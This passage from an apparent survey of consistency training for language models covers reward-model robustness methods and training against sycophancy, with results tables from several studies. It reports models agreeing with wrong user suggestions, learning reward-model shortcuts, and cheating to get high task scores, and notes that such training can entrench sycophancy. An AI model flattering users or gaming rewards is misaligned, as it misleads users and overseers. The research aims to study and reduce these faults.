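They also distinguish situations by what the developer knows. An expert who can name a nuisance can edit it. Someone who knows only that the answer shouldn't depend on which of two microscopes was used can image the same samples with both, without knowing how the images differ. If the developer has neither kind of knowledge, they think robustness probably can't be achieved, which agrees with the theorem from Puli and colleagues.

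### Reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The language model can therefore learn any shortcut in the reward model, such as a preference for long answers. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) points out that the reward model may not be invariant itself. This means the language model can learn a shortcut even when the training is meant to remove a bias.

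Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers labeled to show which is better. If r₁ and r₂ are the reward model's scores for the two answers, the standard formula for the probability that the first is better is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ again turns a number into a probability.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, which adds pairs of both kinds. Its causal graph divides an answer's attributes into two groups. Core attributes, such as factual accuracy and relevance, determine the true score together with the question. Spurious attributes, such as length and formatting, don't directly affect the true score, but they correlate with it because the two groups influence each other. For instance, a clearer explanation may take more words.

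Crome builds its training data in four steps:

1. A language model, which the paper calls the oracle, lists the core attributes that matter for the task.
2. The oracle rewrites answers to raise or lower one of these attributes. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.
3. The developer places pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, under an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
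4. The developer keeps only the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure.

Suppose the question is when the Berlin Wall fell. A degraded answer might say 1979 instead of 1989 and otherwise stay the same. If the question is instead about baking bread, both answers are useless, so the longer one shouldn't score higher. Since step 3 also uses the rewritten answers, it covers cases in which the oracle made an answer longer while making it clearer, without anyone having to list the spurious attributes.

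The filter in the last step can raise the share of mislabelled edits. If the oracle tries to improve an answer but makes it worse, a good reward model's scores will contradict the label, so the filter will tend to keep that pair. How many mislabelled edits a model can tolerate depends on how many shortcuts the other pairs cover.

The loss has one term for preferences and one for ties:

L = −Σ log σ(r_better − r_worse) − (λ/2) Σ [log σ(r₁ − r₂) + log σ(r₂ − r₁)].

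Srivastava and colleagues set λ to 1. The loss for a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. The second term therefore rewards invariance, while the first rewards sensitivity.

#### Results and ablations

RewardBench tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over three training runs. The models are based on the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and compare both answers at once. RRM is an earlier augmentation method that pairs answers with answers to other questions.

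| Training | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Crome | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

The paper's headline gains over RRM, up to 5.4 points on average and 13.2 in safety, are slightly larger than these averages show (5.3 and 12.4). Across three base models and two types of reward model, the average gain ranged from 1.1 to 5.5 points, and accuracy on hard chat fell in three of the six cases. The most dependable result is the safety gain, which was at least 6 points in every case.

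On the validation split of its training data, Crome's accuracy was 74.0%, against 74.6% for standard training and 75.2% for RRM, so better ordinary accuracy doesn't explain the gains.

The ablations compare several ways to make ties, each combined with the pairs in which one core attribute changes. Training on those pairs without any ties gave the least robust models. Ties under an unrelated question did best on RewardBench. Ties made by rewriting the worse answer to match the better one in content but not in style did best on reWordBench, which tests reward models on reworded inputs. Ties made from simple paraphrases also helped, but a paraphrase can change the content by accident.

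The ablations support adding ties to the pairs in which the answer should change. They don't include a model trained on the ties alone, so they can't show how much of the gain comes from the other pairs. The comparison with RRM gives some indication, because RRM also uses answers taken out of context but doesn't edit individual qualities.

#### Training for the same score after rewording

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) train only for invariance in *reWordBench*. They first altered RewardBench in 28 ways that should leave the ranking of the answers unchanged, such as paraphrasing, typing errors and irrelevant code comments. These changes made leading reward models less accurate. One model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from over 95% to 73% when the right and wrong answers swapped formats.

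To make a model more robust, they paraphrased each training answer y as ỹ and added a consistency term:

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²,

where x is the prompt, s is the human score and α is 10. They compared this with plain augmentation, which trains the model to give the paraphrase the score s. Each cell shows accuracy on the original inputs, then on the altered ones.

| Training | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
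| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 93.6 → 78.3 | 70.6 → 54.1 | 84.6 → 75.3 | 86.6 → 65.9 |
| Plain augmentation | 93.0 → 80.8 | 67.5 → 54.6 | 79.8 → 72.6 | 85.2 → 67.0 |
| Consistency term | 90.5 → 82.6 | 66.4 → 57.7 | 78.9 → 73.1 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

On hard chat, the consistency term nearly halved the drop, from 16.6 points to 8.7. But more than half of that reduction came from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the original inputs, while accuracy on the altered ones rose by 3.6 points. On safety, the model became worse on both kinds of input. This is the risk, described earlier, of giving a consistency term a large weight.

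In all four categories, the term still reduced the average drop from alterations other than paraphrases, although training had included none of these alterations. When the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of 64 answers or to choose training data, a language model judged the resulting answers better than those obtained with a standard reward model in up to 59% of comparisons. The same language model had written the paraphrases, so its judgments are weaker evidence than human ratings would be.

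Crome reached 72.7% on Srivastava and colleagues' reconstruction of reWordBench, against 60.0% for standard training and 64.7% for RRM. We can't tell from these results whether Crome is better than the consistency term from Wu and colleagues, because Srivastava and colleagues didn't train a model with that term, and the base models and data differ. One important difference in the results is that Crome improved on altered inputs without losing average accuracy on the original ones, which fits the idea that its pairs also teach sensitivity to relevant changes.

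Rewordings can also show which training examples encourage shortcuts. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) strips the formatting or padding from the preferred answer during training and measures how much its lead over the rejected answer changes. Pairs with a large change get less weight. On the hard part of another benchmark, RM-Bench, this raised a small model's accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0%, which is only chance level for choosing between two answers. Accuracy was 38.5% when the changes were measured only once, before training, because the model's shortcuts had not yet formed.

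#### Who decides what counts as quality

Crome relies on a list of core attributes instead of a list of shortcuts. The oracle supplies this list and also writes the better and worse versions of answers. If it treats confident wording as a sign of accuracy, its edits will train the reward model to prefer confident wording. The examples that pair two answers with an unrelated question and label them a tie might not correct this, because they apply only where neither answer is relevant.

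Srivastava and colleagues tested this dependence by replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with a weaker oracle, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Crome's average fell from 87.8% to 85.2% on RewardBench and from 72.7% to 67.9% on reWordBench. It still beat RRM on both averages, but its lead shrank by half on RewardBench and by more than half on reWordBench. On hard chat, it fell behind RRM (68.8% against 72.0%).

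They take the remaining lead as a sign that the method does more than pass on the oracle's knowledge. That seems right, but the drop is large enough to show that the oracle's quality matters a great deal too. A stronger oracle would probably write more accurate edits, but people would still need to check a sample of them, including whether the oracle chose the attributes they care about.

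## Training language models to ignore irrelevant cues in prompts

People who ask a language model a question often say what they think the answer is. A remark such as "I believe the answer is B" makes many models more likely to choose B, even on questions they would otherwise get right. Researchers call this agreement with a user's stated view sycophancy. The remark is a cue that doesn't change the correct answer, like the lake behind a bird in a photograph. A developer can add such cues to the training prompts and train the model to answer as if they weren't there.

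Developers usually train a model to answer an altered prompt the way it answered the same prompt without the cue, whereas an altered photograph keeps a label that a person supplied. Developers therefore don't need to know the correct answers to the prompts, but the training also preserves the model's mistakes.

### Matching the answer

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the basic method, known as BCT:

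1. Give the model the plain question x and save its answer y, including any step-by-step reasoning.
2. Add a cue that points to a randomly chosen option, which gives the prompt x̃.
3. Train the model to produce y when it receives x̃.

The loss is the usual one for language models,

L_BCT = −Σ log p(yₜ | x̃, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where yₜ is the t-th token (a word or part of a word) of the saved answer. This does the work of a consistency term. But because y stays fixed, the model can't lower the loss by giving every prompt the same answer.

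The random choice in step 2 means that some cues point to the correct answer. If every cue pointed to a wrong answer, the model could learn to reject whatever the user suggests. Chua and colleagues also used 64 paraphrases of the cue and varied where it appeared in the prompt.

The BCT experiments used GPT-3.5, which newer models have long since surpassed. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the model gave a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. The "Are you sure?" and order rows instead show how often its answer changed. The control model was trained on its own answers to prompts without cues.

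| Cue | Before | Control | BCT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| An earlier example in the prompt has a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of all eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

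BCT on one kind of cue reduced that cue's effect by 86% and the average effect of the other cues by 37%. Training with a single wording of the cue instead of many reduced the average effect of the other cues by only 20%. BCT barely changed how much the order of the options affected answers, perhaps because the prompt then contains no added text to ignore. Even without BCT, a control that trained the model only on its own answers cut the effect of the trained cue from 23 points to 16.

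### Matching the activations

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, proposed training the model to have the same activations with and without the cue. Their method, ACT, uses the loss

L_ACT = average over layers l and positions t of ‖h(x̃) − h₀(x)‖²,

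where h is the list for layer l and position t, and h₀ is the same list in the model before training.

A cue adds tokens, so the prompts with and without it don't line up. Irpan and colleagues found that using every position made training unstable, so they compare only the longest stretch of text that both prompts share at the end. This stretch covers the whole question if the cue comes first, but almost nothing if the cue comes last.

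They compared ACT with BCT on several of Google's models. The table shows how often each model avoided a wrong answer the user had suggested. It also shows accuracy on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, when the prompt contained no cue. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Avoided, before | BCT | ACT | Accuracy, before | BCT | ACT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
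| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |

The gains for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest of these models, were small. BCT removed slightly less than a quarter of its remaining sycophancy and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. ACT lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, and its gain of 0.7 points is within the margin of error. Irpan and colleagues conclude that both methods made Flash less susceptible to irrelevant cues, but for sycophancy the evidence supports this only for BCT.

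They also show why the targets should come from the model itself. Training Flash on saved answers from GPT-3.5 lowered its accuracy to 66.4% and made it more sycophantic. BCT and ACT can also train models to refuse disguised harmful requests, though BCT made Flash refuse more harmless requests too.

### Variants from 2026

Attention heads in a language model carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and each head gives every earlier token a weight. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduced AttCT, which penalises differences between these weights with and without the cue, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence. On new questions, AttCT left about 2% of the cue's original effect, averaged over five models.

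Rate matching, or RMCT, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, give its reward as

−(p − p₀)(z − p),

where p is how often the model gives the cued option with the cue, p₀ is how often it does so without it, and z is 1 if this answer is the cued option and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model chooses B 70% of the time with the cue and 30% without. Choosing B then earns −0.12 and choosing anything else earns +0.28, until the two rates match.

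BCT trains on a fixed stock of answers that the model wrote before training began. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead have the model answer the cued prompt afresh at every step. A frozen copy of the original model, which gets the prompt without the cue, then scores each token yₜ of that answer. Training lowers the average of

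log p(yₜ | x̃) − log p₀(yₜ | x),

where p₀ belongs to the frozen copy and both probabilities also depend on the tokens before yₜ. Across three models, the rate of sycophantic answers fell from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for the BCT approach. The method also largely avoided the losses of ability that fixed answers caused, which in one case reached 28 points on a mathematics test.

### Cues that name the correct answer

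All of these evaluations used cues that pointed to wrong answers, so a model could score well by ignoring everything a user suggests. In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues tested what happens when the cue is right. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions. Every training prompt began with a user's suggestion, which was correct for 239 of the questions. The models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning.

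Two rates measure the influence of a cue:

- **Harmful-cue following** is the share of questions the model answers correctly without a cue on which a wrong cue makes it give the cued answer.
- **Helpful-cue following** is the share of questions the model answers wrongly without a cue on which a correct cue makes it answer correctly.

Gupta and colleagues call a method selective if it lowers the harmful rate by at least 5 points and the helpful rate by at most half as much. To test this, they put six wordings of the cue in four places in each of 400 new questions. The first two columns of figures below come from a separate test set with wrong cues only, and the last three from the 400 questions. Rates are percentages, and drops are in points.

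| Model and training | Harmful rate, trained cue | Harmful rate, five other kinds of cue | Harmful drop | Helpful drop | Helpful drop / harmful drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma, original | 49.0 | 54.6 | | | |
| Gemma, BCT | 11.6 | 42.1 | 30.4 | 38.4 | 1.26 |
| Gemma, ACT | 24.1 | 47.9 | 25.2 | 30.9 | 1.23 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 25.7 | 48.6 | 21.2 | 28.0 | 1.32 |
| Gemma, RMCT | 9.1 | 28.2 | 37.7 | 41.6 | 1.10 |
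| Llama, original | 55.5 | 42.1 | | | |
| Llama, BCT | 35.0 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 14.6 | 3.55 |
| Llama, ACT | 23.6 | 32.6 | 18.6 | 24.7 | 1.33 |
| Llama, AttCT | 27.4 | 34.8 | 17.1 | 23.2 | 1.36 |
| Llama, RMCT | 4.2 | 18.8 | 38.0 | 47.3 | 1.24 |

Every method made the models better at resisting the trained cue, and none came close to the limit of 0.5 for a selective method. RMCT looks best, but part of its success on Gemma came from the model's tendency to answer D, which it did on 54% of questions without a cue. A model that answers D whatever the user says will appear to resist every cue that names another letter.

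The ratios slightly overstate the loss of helpful influence. The original models followed correct cues more often than wrong ones, so correct cues had more influence to lose. When each drop is measured as a share of its starting rate, the ratios are between 0.84 and 1.06, except for Llama with BCT. The rates for correct and wrong cues were also measured on different questions.

Comparing correct and wrong cues on the same questions avoids this second problem. Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model answered wrongly both before and after training, and added a cue for either the correct option or another wrong one. When the cue came before the options, ACT cut the rate at which Gemma followed correct cues from 66% to 9%, and wrong cues from 58% to 4%. Across all four methods and both models, the two drops differed by at most 7 percentage points.

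The original Gemma was hardly selective on these questions either (66% against 58%), so training had little selectivity to remove. This is unsurprising, because a bare suggestion gives the model nothing to check when it can't answer the question.

Whether a model should ignore a suggestion that comes without reasons depends on how often such suggestions are right. If they are right no more often than chance, ignoring them is the invariance the developer wanted. But users may be right more often than that, and then their opinion is evidence, much as habitat is evidence for identifying an animal. In this training data, the suggestion was right 20% of the time, roughly what random choice among four or five options would give. As Gupta and colleagues point out, all four losses are lowest when the model ignores the cue, so some reduction in helpful influence was to be expected. Their contribution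 is to show how large the reduction is and that it occurs with all four methods.

### Moving the cue

The next table shows the percentage of harmful-cue following that each method removed, by cue position. In training, every cue came before the question.

| Model and training | Before the question | Just before the options | Just after the options | End of the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
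| Gemma, BCT | 95.1 | 88.5 | 40.3 | 18.0 |
| Gemma, ACT | 92.0 | 79.1 | 12.7 | 9.3 |
| Gemma, AttCT | 91.2 | 78.4 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| Gemma, RMCT | 92.4 | 91.8 | 54.2 | 38.2 |
| Llama, BCT | 72.0 | 45.5 | −15.2 | −20.7 |
| Llama, ACT | 92.5 | 69.8 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
| Llama, AttCT | 92.0 | 66.5 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Llama, RMCT | 97.3 | 92.3 | 74.7 | 61.5 |

Most of the protection disappeared when the cue came after the options, except with RMCT on Llama. BCT even made Llama follow late cues more often than before. RMCT's apparent protection on Gemma again came partly from the preference for D. Under a stricter count that accounts for this preference, the reduction was only 18% when the cue came just after the options and 10% when it came at the end.

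When Gupta and colleagues compared early and late cues of similar strength, ACT on Llama still removed 82% of harmful-cue following for cues placed before the options and 17% for cues placed after them. The greater initial influence of late cues therefore doesn't fully explain the difference. New wordings made little difference for cues placed before the options.

This seems to be because the training varied the cue's wording but not its position. When the researchers ran BCT with cues in all four positions, as Chua and colleagues had in effect done, it removed 93% of harmful-cue following on Gemma and 55% on Llama for cues at the end of the prompt. On Llama, however, the reduction for cues before the question fell from 72% to 38%.

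### The heads that carry the cue

Earlier work by the same researchers identified a few attention heads through which a cue affects the answer. Some "reader" heads attend from the answer position to the cued letter, and "writer" heads carry much of the cue's effect on the answer. If training had dismantled this pathway, the remaining errors would have to arise elsewhere.

To test this, Gupta and colleagues took questions on which a cue still misled a trained model. They replaced the activations of these heads (seven in Gemma and three in Llama) with their values from the prompt without the cue. This corrected 84% to 91% of the errors in the trained Gemma models and 60% to 81% in the trained Llama models, compared with 82% in the original Gemma model and 65% in the original Llama model. Replacing the activations of random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

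The pathway therefore still exists and still causes errors. But the test examines only questions on which the training failed, so it doesn't show what the heads do where it worked. Two further results give some indication for ACT and AttCT:

- Copying the attention weights of either block of layers before the pathway from the trained model into the original one reproduced roughly half to three-quarters of the corrections. Copying the layers after it reproduced at most 8%.
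- In Gemma, the reader heads attended about a fifth less to the trained cue on questions that the training had fixed, and at most 2% less on the others.

These methods may thus weaken the signal before it reaches the pathway, though the attention figures are only a correlation.

### Attempts to make the training selective

A natural remedy is to choose targets that take the cue into account. Gupta and colleagues tried two versions with BCT. The first, Bayes-BCT, assumes the user is right with probability r. It multiplies the model's original probability for the cued option by r and the probability for each of the other K − 1 options by (1 − r)/(K − 1), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the model gives A 50%, B 30%, and C and D 10% each, and the user suggests B. With r = 0.8, the probability of B rises to 84%, and the developer draws the training target from the new probabilities.

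The second, gold-gated BCT, uses the correct answers. It keeps the model's own answer if it is right, corrects it if only the cue is right, and drops the question if both are wrong. The table gives the results for Gemma and for two other changes. Response-only BCT computes the loss on the answer alone, leaves out the general instruction data that the other versions mix in, and uses a higher learning rate.

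| Training | Harmful drop | Helpful drop | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BCT | 30.4 | 38.4 | 1.26 |
| Bayes-BCT, r = 0.8 | 19.1 | 27.6 | 1.45 |
| Gold-gated BCT | 22.9 | 24.3 | 1.06 |
| BCT with cues in four places | 53.4 | 66.8 | 1.25 |
| Response-only BCT | 56.5 | 65.2 | 1.15 |
| Own answers, no cues | 16.2 | 16.9 | 1.05 |

None of these methods is selective. Bayes-BCT and gold-gated BCT mostly weakened the cue's overall effect, and on Llama neither clearly reduced harmful-cue following. Bayes-BCT failed because its targets move towards the suggestion whether or not it is right. Gold-gated BCT's failure is more discouraging because its targets are always correct. By a rough count, it left Gemma with about 690 training questions, and the cue was right on a third of them. That may be too few to teach a small model when to trust a suggestion.

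Gupta and colleagues wrote down their predictions before each experiment, and 14 of the 27 they scored came true. They list several limits. Both models are small and answered without reasoning, although BCT and RMCT were designed for models that reason first. Each training run used one kind of cue. Each method kept its own settings, so the methods' rankings may reflect those settings. The analysis of the heads in Llama rests on a single training run, and the researchers hadn't planned the comparisons of right and wrong cues in advance.

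### Rewarding correct answers

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, had more success with reinforcement learning. Their training questions have two options, and a claim about majority opinion, such as "90% of people believe option X is better", points to the correct one exactly half the time. The model reasons before it answers and earns these rewards, plus 0.1 for the right format:

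| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cue is wrong | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Cue is right | 1.0 | −0.3 |

The model gets no bonus for agreeing with a correct cue, so that it doesn't learn to follow cues. Wang and colleagues argue that the best policy is therefore to ignore the cue. This isn't quite true for a model that can't tell which answer is correct, because the rewards push it slightly towards contradicting the user. Its average reward is 0.25 if it always follows the cue, 0.43 if it guesses and 0.60 if it always chooses the other option.

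The results show little sign of this. The table gives percentage accuracy for Qwen3-4B on subjects absent from training.

| Cue | Training | No cue | Correct cue | Wrong cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority opinion (used in training) | Before | 77.0 | 83.8 | 70.1 |
| | After | 84.4 | 91.9 | 83.3 |
| Expert opinion | Before | 77.0 | 82.5 | 73.1 |
| | After | 84.4 | 87.9 | 75.6 |

With the trained cue, the harm from a wrong suggestion fell from 6.9 points to 1.1, while the benefit from a correct one rose from 6.8 points to 7.5. Gupta and colleagues looked for this pattern and didn't find it. The pattern didn't extend to expert opinion, where the harm from a wrong cue relative to no cue rose from 3.9 points to 8.8. Accuracy with wrong expert cues improved only because the model became more accurate in general.

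Wang and colleagues also report a 39-point gain on a test with irrelevant personal details, but this result is hard to trust. The "before" figures for that test are nearly identical to those for a different set of questions, which looks like a copying error.

In another run, they trained only on wrong cues. The share of answers that stayed the same after a wrong cue rose from 63.6% to 84.2%, but with correct cues it fell from 90.4% to 71.2%, so the model had learned to oppose the cue. In a separate test with only correct expert endorsements, the standard method increased the benefit of the endorsements from 7.3 points to 12.7, so it hadn't taught the model to discount experts in general. The percentages fit a test of 150 questions, in which case the method added seven correct answers when the endorsement was present.

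The comparison with BCT does not show what caused the difference in results. Wang and colleagues reward correct answers, so their method needs questions whose answers are known, but gold-gated BCT also used correct answers and failed. Reasoning may be the more important difference, because a model that works out the answer can check a suggestion against it. Wang and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions with cues from templates, on models with at most eight billion parameters.

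Gupta and colleagues report that Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal found in 2025 that training a model only to resist persuasion makes it worse at accepting useful persuasion. Training on pairs of better and worse responses can teach it to do both. Yang and Yeung later found that this worked on one benchmark where training the model only to imitate the better responses didn't. This training, like the counterfactual pairs used for reward models, includes cases in which the answer should change.

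### When the model's own answers are the problem

BCT and ACT assume that the model behaves well when there is no cue. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They gave models a known fault, applied consistency training, and then measured the fault again.

Researchers made models sycophantic by training them on greatest common divisor problems in which the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. After this training, the models also confirmed wrong answers. The table shows the average change in the rate of each fault, in percentage points, over 20 runs.

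| Fault | ACT | BCT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeing with wrong answers | +18.8 | +10.0 |
| Cheating to get a high score on a task | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broad misbehaviour after training on narrow bad advice | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Using a shortcut in restaurant reviews | +9.5 | −13.2 |

ACT made sycophancy worse in 18 of 20 runs. BCT also increased it, but not by a statistically significant amount, and the shortcut didn't change significantly in either direction. Both methods greatly reduced the other two faults.

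Africa and Mani's explanation is that a sycophantic model's answers to the plain prompts often already contain the fault, so training the model to repeat them reinforces it. This is plausible but incomplete, because the plain prompt in their own example only asks for a greatest common divisor and offers no opinion to agree with. They also suggest that a fault survives if it takes much the same form in every context. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed template of praise and confirmation, while the cheating varied widely.

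The danger seems greatest early in a model's development. In a comparison of Llama models, consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in models without instruction tuning (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), but hardly changed it in instruction-tuned models. A developer can reduce the risk by checking the plain answers first and dropping the bad ones, though this loses some of the convenience of training without labels.

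### An evaluation with correct and wrong cues

A test for cue training should compare the model before and after training on the same prompts:

1. **Collect new questions and record the model's answers without a cue.** Use the full answer. In the work by Gupta and colleagues, the first token alone gave a different answer on up to a fifth of prompts.
2. **Write two cues for each question in the same words.** One names the correct option. The other names a wrong option that the model didn't choose by itself.
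3. **Put each cue in several places**, including after the options and at the end. Use some wordings and kinds of cue that were absent from training, and report new questions and new kinds of cue separately.
4. **Add a placebo** as a control, such as "I have been thinking about this question".
5. **Report the drops for correct and wrong cues separately.** A ratio means little when the harmful drop is small, as it was for BCT on Llama.
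6. **Check how often the model gives each letter without a cue**, to detect habits like the preference for D.

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly without a cue. The table shows invented results for it and for two trained versions.

| | Original | Version A | Version B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful-cue following | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Helpful-cue following | 65% | 15% | 55% |
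| Accuracy when the cue is wrong | 30% | 54% | 54% |
| Accuracy when the cue is correct | 86% | 66% | 82% |
| Accuracy when 80% of cues are correct | 74.8% | 63.6% | 76.4% |

A test with only wrong cues couldn't distinguish the two versions, but version A is less accurate than the original model when users are right more than about 55% of the time. The developer therefore needs to estimate how often users are right, and should repeat the calculation for each position of the cue.

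A last set of prompts should include reasons for the suggested answer, sound in half the prompts and flawed in the other half. It may be acceptable for a model to ignore a bare "I believe the answer is B", since that gives it nothing to evaluate, but a model that also ignores a sound derivation has become less sensitive to evidence.
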